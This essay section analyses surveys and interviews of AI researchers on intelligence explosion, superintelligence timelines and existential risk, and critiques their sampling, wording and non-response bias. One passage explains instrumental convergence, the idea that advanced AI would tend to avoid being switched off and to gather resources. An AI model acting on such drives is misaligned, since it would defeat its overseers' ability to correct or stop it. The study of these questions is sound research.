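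Müller and Bostrom had asked almost the same question in their 2012–13 poll, but with a slightly lower threshold. They asked about a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.

| Respondents | Superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, attendees of conferences on general AI | 15% | 90% |
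| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The enthusiasts at the conferences on general AI raise the pooled figure of 75%, just as they made the pooled date for human-level AI earlier. Other respondents' answers are steady. Grace and colleagues found the same medians in 2016, 2022 and 2023 on every explosion question except the thirty-year chance of superintelligence, which rose from 50% to 60%.

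Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, but the median opinion on whether an intelligence explosion would follow did not change. ChatGPT and the other events of that year apparently persuaded many researchers that human-level AI was nearer, but not that it would cause an intelligence explosion. The answer bands in the argument question are twenty points wide, so the survey could have missed small changes, but there was no large shift toward the singularity writers' view.

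A smooth curve drawn through the medians suggests how quickly respondents expected takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. On this curve, the chance of a tenfold speed-up in technological progress reaches 50% about ten years after HLMI, and the chance of superintelligence reaches 50% about twenty years after. This takeoff is slow by the standards of singularity writers, but a tenfold speed-up within a decade would still be far from ordinary.

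The *AI 2027* scenario looks unlikely by this measure. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a median 10% chance of superintelligence within two years after HLMI. Multiplying these gives 1%, and the scenario requires both events within a single year. The true figure is probably higher, since people who expect HLMI soon may also expect a faster takeoff. Still, at least in 2023, researchers who saw human-level AI by 2027 as unlikely but plausible mostly did not think the same of the rest of the scenario.

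Respondents thought a tenfold speed-up within two years was more likely than superintelligence within two years, even though singularity writers usually expect superintelligence to cause the speed-up. The gap may mean little, because different people answered the two questions. But it also fits Forethought's version of the loop, in which a very large number of merely human-level researchers could be enough to cause the speed-up.

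Some other answers are relevant to the start of the loop, when AI takes over AI research. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028. AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully take over four occupations. Between the 2016 and 2023 forecasts, the dates moved later for lorry drivers, surgeons and shop assistants but earlier for AI researchers. In 2023, 60% of respondents thought their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half. This is weak evidence that they saw a loop beginning, because growth in money, chips and staff could explain the faster progress without any feedback from AI.

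### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, set out to show that Müller and Bostrom had misjudged the field. AAAI sent his one question to 193 of its fellows, members honoured for their contributions. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

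Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come and then drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. A fellow who expects it in forty years may well want work on the safety problems to start now.

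They were right about that, and the answer options cause a second problem. "More than 25 years" meant after 2041, which fit Bostrom's mid-century forecast. Even Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was 29 years away at the time. The largest group in the poll therefore mixes people who think superintelligence is centuries away with people who broadly agree with the writers Etzioni was criticising.

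The 25% who said "never" rejected superintelligence at any date, a much stronger position than calling an explosion unlikely, and they were among the most honoured people in the field. If the 80 respondents were typical of the fellows, a sizeable minority of senior researchers in 2016 rejected even the weakest of the singularity writers' claims. The poll didn't measure views on takeoff speed, though, since a fellow could expect superintelligence to arrive after a century of slow, steady progress.

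### Knowing the vocabulary

Another way to measure a community's standing is to test whether outsiders recognise its technical terms, as they should if its ideas have spread. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this on 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and added some AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme.

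One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system built to cure cancer and a system built to win at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, and both would do better with more computing power. So each has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, although nobody gave it either goal. Writers on the singularity use this idea to argue that a superintelligence could be dangerous without malice.

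At least 37% of respondents had heard of the term, not the 21% given in the paper's abstract. In Field's detailed results, 37% knew at least a little about it, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The 21% seems to be the share who knew it fairly well or better. 77% had either never heard of "coherent extrapolated volition" or knew only the name. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

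Field also asked control questions about ordinary machine-learning concepts, and 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, even though it is a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from data. Specialists forget or never learn many of their own field's terms, so not knowing a term, as in the numbers above, is weak evidence that its subject has low standing.

Field also asked whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed, far more than knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, so some respondents accept the idea without being familiar with its name. Safety researchers account for little of this agreement. They averaged 3.71 on a five-point scale, not far above the academics' 3.35.

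Familiarity is therefore best read as a measure of attention. Field collected his answers no later than January 2025, and 70% of the academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so by that measure the singularity writers' community was still fairly isolated. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the safety terms least well, and he suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. But his data are also consistent with worry coming first, since people who already fear advanced AI have more reason to read about it.

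Some of his other results show that this group doesn't divide neatly into "for" and "against". He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is roughly the kind of system that could run the loop. Only 27% of his respondents thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, and 42% agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both of the last two statements, perhaps because they were thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI.

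### Has self-improvement already begun?

In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement already existed. Another 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. According to Playtech, the poll's definition required that the process could continue with little human involvement.

The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), published less than two weeks before the poll opened, found that the leading companies disagree about how much an AI must do by itself for the term to apply. Some use it for any contribution by AI to improving a model, and others only for AI that does the whole job alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that developers had for years used one generation of models to write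 code for the next. Anthropic said that its Claude model was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task from a general instruction, with people still supervising.

Under the loose definition, the people who said "it already exists" were describing how companies work, but under the strict one they were making a bold claim that Anthropic itself was not making. The poll's definition falls in between, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "little" involvement means.

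Their answers on superintelligence suggest that most of them did not take self-improvement to mean a runaway process. About 27 people said self-improvement already existed, but only about six said the same of superintelligence, so at least 21 believed that self-improvement had started but had not yet produced superintelligence. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough. At least 17 of these people must also have said that self-improvement already existed or would within two years. They may have expected self-improvement to stall or to produce the breakthrough, and one more question would have shown which.

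With so few respondents, the true figure behind the 26.2% could be anywhere from about 19% to 35%, even if the sample were random. The combined share who answered "now" or "within two years" is 47.6%, with a range from 38% to 57%, so the poll can't show whether a majority holds that view. The sample is also too small to compare regions, because it included only about 22 North Americans, and a percentage based on 22 people can be off by twenty points either way.

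The sample may also have been unrepresentative. In mid-September several heads of AI companies had joined a public call to slow the technology down, and researchers alarmed by the news may have been more likely to respond. Still, even in a small poll, if a quarter of respondents hold a view, it is very unlikely that only 1–2% of the wider field does.

Most of the same respondents took the danger seriously, but they did not agree that it was the main one. Asked whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. As the greatest risk of the next ten years, however, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. A majority wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow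 down (39.2%) or pause (15.7%), but people can support a slowdown for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion.

### Economists' doubts and a measurement

Economists approach the question through returns to research, the quantity *r* in Forethought's formula. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a late 2026 post by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, summarises work by two other economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had sped up but that each further unit cost more than the last. They concluded from an economic model of self-improvement that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

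In Forethought's toy model, growth can explode even while ideas get harder to find, as long as the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate, so diminishing returns do not rule out an intelligence explosion. The finding by Garicano and Imas is a good reason to lower one's estimate of *r*, but a survey that recorded only whether economists "expect diminishing returns" would miss the point in dispute, which is whether AI workforce growth can outpace them.

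In September 2026, Smith had also published a guest post by the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that an explosion was not imminent. Naam's reasons included diminishing returns, the need for exponentially more chips and money, and evidence from OpenAI that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He also pointed out that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating.

On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cast doubt on that last point with a report on the eleven weeks four of its researchers had spent at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, they concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests, and that most of the speedup came from AI itself. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell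 by how much. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic withheld the most important data as trade secrets.

If the figure is right, it supports the first half of the argument that AI Impacts tested in 2023, which is that AI speeds up AI research. The second half requires technological progress in general to become more than ten times faster, and a doubling at one company is far short of that. The doubling could also be a one-off gain from a better tool, whereas an explosion would require the speed-up to keep growing as each generation of AI built the next. METR (2025) had already found that people disagreed considerably about how to interpret such measurements, and it ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they disagreed. The Cybernews respondents answered about four weeks before the Anthropic report came out, and AI Impacts'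 299 respondents answered three years before it.

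## How sampling and wording change the answer

The two largest surveys of AI researchers asked different questions about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. In 2023, AI Impacts found that the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing such an outcome. A year later, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Singularity writers who warn of extinction can cite the first figure, and their critics can cite the second. The figures can both be right, because a researcher can give such an outcome a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. Each figure also depends on who answered and how the team worded the question.

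### A probability and a priority

AI Impacts told everyone who took its October 2023 survey to assume that human-level AI (HLMI) will exist at some point. It asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three more direct questions. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
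|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The median estimate for loss of control is nevertheless twice as high, mostly because people answer in round numbers. When 47% of answers are 10% or higher, the median is 5%, and when 51% are, it jumps to 10%. A four-point difference between samples of this size could be chance.

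The London survey had a very different design. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers posted to four AI categories of an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. Of the 7,595 people who started it, 5,318 completed it. The team analysed the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. The first results came out in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

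Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest took neither side. The question did not define AGI. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out that it also gave no date, and that the survey preceded reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Someone who expects AGI in 2400 could have agreed, so the 51% can't be compared with Kurzweil's 2029 forecast.

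The 3% figure comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
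| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Besides existential risk, three of these categories come close to what singularity writers fear. "Alignment and control" covers AI that does not follow human values or escapes human control, "advanced AI" covers superintelligent or sentient systems, and "disempowerment" covers the loss of human agency or meaning through automation. Together with existential risk they add up to 10.4%, but one answer about losing control of a superintelligence could appear in several categories. Such overlap was common, since the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%. The share of respondents whose main worry was of this kind is therefore between 4.0%, the size of the largest of the four categories, and 10.4%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who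 did most of the coding, thinks the results correct the media's focus on extinction. But she writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, but no worry got more than 11%. If 3.4% makes existential risk a marginal concern, privacy and inequality are nearly as marginal. The same respondents also ticked possible harms on a list, choosing as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, while 8.8% named misinformation as their greatest worry and 4.0% named privacy. Asking for a single worry made the figures roughly nine to sixteen times smaller.

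A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but thinks a flood of misinformation is nearly certain may name misinformation as the greater concern. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who chose extreme concern.

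A sceptic can still object that a 5% chance of everybody dying ought to outweigh fake videos, so people who give that estimate but worry more about something else may not really believe it. Or they may believe it but think the danger is distant, or that they can do nothing about it. Neither team asked the same people for both a probability and their greatest worry, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

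### The two teams' criticisms

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts framed its survey in ways that undermine its value. In their view, asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The point about special access is reasonable, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. The claim about other kinds of risk goes too far, because most of the survey's eleven scenarios were not about extinction.

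Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. That objection applies to the question about long-run outcomes, but the three direct questions about extinction did not include this assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. His objection is harder to answer, because people who imagine different mechanisms are in effect answering different questions, and their median does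 not measure opinion on any one of them.

Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in the AI Impacts FAQ that the invitation was vaguely worded and that trying different logos and affiliations in 2022 had no clear effect on response rates. Payment should also have brought in people with no strong views. AI Impacts first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, then extended the offer to everyone when the paid group responded at a much higher rate.

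Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end of the survey, which limits how far the results could be skewed by unconcerned people quitting when they saw the questions about extinction, as others suspect they did. Grace works out the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction did not come up until the third.

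Her best evidence comes from people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction was also 5%, so committed worriers cannot have produced the result by themselves. But sceptics can use the same finding. If people who have hardly considered a subject give the same number as everyone else, they may be using it as a conventional way to say "unlikely but not impossible", with little calculation behind it.

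Grace in turn criticises the London survey. She puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own, and says that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%. The 4% and 7.6% figures are compatible because the London team counted everyone who started the survey, while Grace counted only those whose answers the team analysed. Dividing the number of people who finished by the number of addresses emailed gives 5% for the London survey and 13% for AI Impacts. The consent rule is a legitimate reason for excluding completed surveys, but the exclusions could still have changed the results. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely.

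The two teams also surveyed different populations. AI Impacts' list was made up of people who had published in leading AI venues, while the London list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The two surveys might therefore have disagreed even if everyone contacted had responded.

### How much non-response could matter

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. A simple calculation shows how large it could be in the worst case. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who hold some view. Respondents who hold the view then make up *rp* of everyone invited. The people who didn't answer make up 1 − *r*, and anything from none to all of them might hold it. Therefore

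*rp* ≤ true share ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

In the 2023 survey, 15% of those invited responded, and 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be correct. Without any assumption about the 85% who didn't respond, we can say only that the share among everyone invited is between about 4% and 89%. The lower limit (0.15 × 0.29) assumes that none of the nonrespondents would agree, and the upper limit adds 0.85 by assuming that all of them would. For the London survey's 3.4%, with 3,718 responses from 99,516 invitations, the limits are about 0.1% and 96%.

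The range is always 1 − *r* wide, where *r* is the response rate, regardless of how many people are invited. If AI Impacts sent four times as many invitations and got the same response rate, the range would still be 85 points wide, so it means little to call a survey the largest ever.

The extremes are very unlikely, and it is more useful to ask how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn a conclusion. A majority of everyone invited would think the explosion argument likely only if 54% of non-respondents did. That is nearly twice the share among respondents, which would be a surprisingly large difference. The 5% median for extinction is less secure. In the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would drop below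 5%. A nine-point difference is quite possible, although the median might then be 3% or 4%, which would change few people's view of the risk.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see how the groups differed. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

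These gaps would matter only if the groups also held different opinions, and mostly they did not. Academics and industry researchers both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. The worst long-run outcome was given at least a 5% chance by 59% of authors with at least 1,000 citations, 58% of all respondents, and 48% of people who had spent twenty years or more in their field. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than others and gave extinction a median probability of 10%, so a sample with more of them would produce forecasts slightly closer to those of the singularity writers.

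This comparison reduces the worry about non-response but does not remove it, because two people with the same job, region and citation count can have opposite opinions. It could not have detected Dietterich, who declined because of his opinion of the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they were not taking part. Only twelve people used it, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to take attention from other problems.

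Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which other researchers asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same range of outcomes, with a response rate of 20%. The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The typical researcher who publishes at these conferences appears to give a low single-digit probability, though the exact figure seems to depend on who runs the survey.

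### Tasks, occupations and 69 years

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference. In the clearest case in its data, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would outdo human workers at every *task* (the HLMI question), and others when machines would outdo them at every *occupation* (which it calls full automation of labour). In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

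An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular occupations and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is especially hard to automate seems likely to give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Some respondents may also believe that a job is more than its tasks, in which case part of the gap reflects their views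 rather than how the questions were asked.

The form of the answer also matters. Forecasts from respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods reached a 50% chance of HLMI twice as far in the future as forecasts from those who named years.

| Question in October 2023 | Even-odds date | Years after Kurzweil's 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents name years | 2040 | 11 |
| All tasks, respondents give probabilities | 2057 | 28 |
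| All tasks, both forms combined | 2047 | 18 |
| All occupations, both forms combined | 2116 | 87 |

Kurzweil's date is early by every version of the question, but it looks only somewhat early by some versions and absurd by others. A third method gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. On that assumption, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, or by about 2042. The method is crude, because success in separate areas need not produce a machine that can do everything.

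Wording can have an even larger effect on small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an experiment that the institute published in 2023. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The first figure is about 750,000 times the second. The participants were college graduates from the general public, and Grace doubts that AI researchers would behave the same way. She argues that a researcher who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave probabilities well above 5%. This is a good reply to the idea that 5% means practically zero, but it doesn't show that 5%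 is more accurate than 1%.

Answers also change, for better reasons, when the question sets a different condition. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid, so a headline that left out the condition could accurately give either number.

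### What the "rapid progress" figure meant

The first wave of the same panel, LEAP, led to a dispute over one number. In the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated the figure as the odds experts gave the technology leaders' timeline.

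Bouchard noticed that the 23% was a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. The questionnaire asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win, but the 90% can't be worked out from the 55% alone.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal separates three questions that the LEAP report had conflated. The table, adapted from titotal's examples, shows how a panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer each one.

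| Question | Her assumptions about the panel | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | None needed | 23% |
| Will "rapid" be the panel's most common choice? | 90% likely if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 86% of panelists if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 35% |

The last answer is the average of the two possible vote shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is: 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. It is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. With a different scoring rule, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely result.

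The calculation also works backwards. If a panelist with the same assumptions about her colleagues answered 23%, she would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. The published figure could therefore mean that experts gave the kind of scenario singularity writers describe either nearly one chance in four or about one in twenty. Panelists probably differed in how they read the question, which ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and reanalyzing the answers cannot show what the others meant.

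The institute corrected the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute can score a forecast of the panel's vote but not a direct forecast of "rapid progress". They also said, fairly, that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. By 2026 the institute had improved its wording, and its AGI question asked for a probability. The answer still mixed beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel, because the question depended on the panel's later agreement.

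Bouchard also complained about anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to stay close to whatever the question presents. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress than that had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard gave it less than one chance in a thousand of happening by 2030. On programming, later evidence supports the less sceptical readers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was completing software tasks that take an expert about three hours, with 80% success. A label such as "slow" is of little use in a survey when readers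 disagree this much about what it describes.

### What a better survey would look like

None of these problems requires a new method. A survey designed to measure how marginal the singularity writers' claims are could do the following:

1. **Draw a probability sample.** The team lists a defined population, such as everyone who published at named venues in the past two years plus research staff at the leading AI companies, and picks people at random with known chances. It samples company staff more heavily, because they are few, and reports their answers separately as well as in a weighted total.
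2. **Start with an open question.** Respondents say what worries them and what they expect from AI before any question mentions extinction or an explosion. Two people code the answers independently, and the team publishes how often they agreed and how much the categories overlap.
3. **Ask about each proposition separately.** Respondents say whether an intelligence explosion is possible, how likely it is if AI takes over AI research, how likely it is overall, how likely it is by 2030 and by 2045, and how much priority it deserves now. They give numbers, so no answer band can straddle 50%, and they can say that they have never thought about it.
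4. **Get a probability and a priority from the same people.** This would show whether those who give extinction 5% also rank it among their main worries, and if not, why not.
5. **Vary the wording at random.** Some respondents get tasks and others occupations, and some give percentages while others give "1 in X". A small group gets both versions, together with a reminder that one seems to imply the other, and explains any difference.
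6. **Pay for a high response rate, not a large sample.** AI Impacts spent roughly $100,000 on payments of $50. The same money would pay 500 people $200 each. If they were half of a random sample of 1,000, the worst-case range for non-response would shrink from 85 points to 50, while the ordinary margin of error would grow only from about two points to four. Whether $200 would persuade half of them is uncertain, so a pilot should test several amounts.
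7. **Follow up the people who don't answer.** Grace herself suggests paying some of them much more than $50. The team could pick 100 of the 500 non-respondents at random, telephone them, and offer a larger payment for answering two questions. If 60 agreed, the range would shrink again, from 50 points to about 20, give or take the sampling error in so small a group. Their answers would also provide a direct estimate of how far reluctant researchers differ from willing ones, which no survey of the field has yet had.

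## Interviews and what researchers think their colleagues believe

Surveys rarely show why people hold their opinions or whether they would voice them in front of colleagues. Both questions matter here because defenders of the singularity writers say that many researchers agree with those writers but keep quiet about it. The fullest evidence on researchers' reasons comes from 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. The best source on whether researchers would voice their opinions is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), which reports a survey from May and June 2022. In it, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, gave their own views and guessed everyone else's.

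### The 25 interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. They recruited in three ways:

- Seven participants had written relevant papers. The team searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and contacted authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had argued for or against an explosion.
- Eight had taken part in 2024 workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, on subjects such as self-improving models.
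- Ten came through personal contacts. Some were connections from the AI safety training programme that funded the study, and others were people whom earlier participants recommended, sometimes because they disagreed with them.

Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, which the team defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four had left such a company, nine were at universities (five of them PhD students), three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

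Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least eleven people both feared the automation of research and doubted that it would cause explosive growth. That combination is reasonable because two common worries about automated research don't depend on runaway growth. In eighteen interviews, participants worried that it would speed up every other danger from AI, and in seventeen, that regulators and the public would fall behind.

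The doubts were mostly about bottlenecks. Eleven participants mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished running experiments from having good ideas for them, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will matter. If people have to keep doing that part of research, they limit the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts.

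Twenty out of 25 interviewees does not establish that 80% of AI researchers agree. If the sample had been random, the true share could still be from about 61% to 91%, and this sample was not random. Most people who publish on recursive self-improvement or attend workshops about it presumably find it worth their time, and 157 of the people invited did not take part. The interviewers also asked how the risk compared with others only after a long conversation about it. In the London survey, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk when asked an open question about AI worries. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus.

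The counts also depend on how the team sorted the answers. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts. To classify participants' positions for the charts, the team gave the anonymised transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which could label a position unclear. No second person coded the interviews independently. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use. But in the results section, only ten of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this of companies, and six others gave mixed answers.

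Interviews are much better at showing that a combination of views exists and what reasons people give for it. A questionnaire that sorted respondents into "worried" and "sceptical" would have missed the eleven who were both.

### The divide between companies and universities

All the participants at leading companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement. One was impressed that the company's leaders themselves raised the dangers and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that these discussions included even colleagues who did not believe in AGI. University participants often said they had given the subject little thought. Most company researchers saw a clear path of small improvements leading to AI that does AI research, while academics were more divided and several expected major obstacles.

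Some interviewees did not fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher criticised the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected gradual change.

Larger surveys show little sign of the divide. Karanam reports that about the same share of London respondents in universities and industry named existential risk, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey both groups gave extinction a median chance of 5%. But these questions were about extinction, and people who agree about that can still disagree about an intelligence explosion. The surveys also counted researchers at many ordinary firms as "industry", whereas the company group in the interviews came from only five companies. The divide may therefore be between a handful of companies and everyone else, including the rest of industry, but no large survey has tested this.

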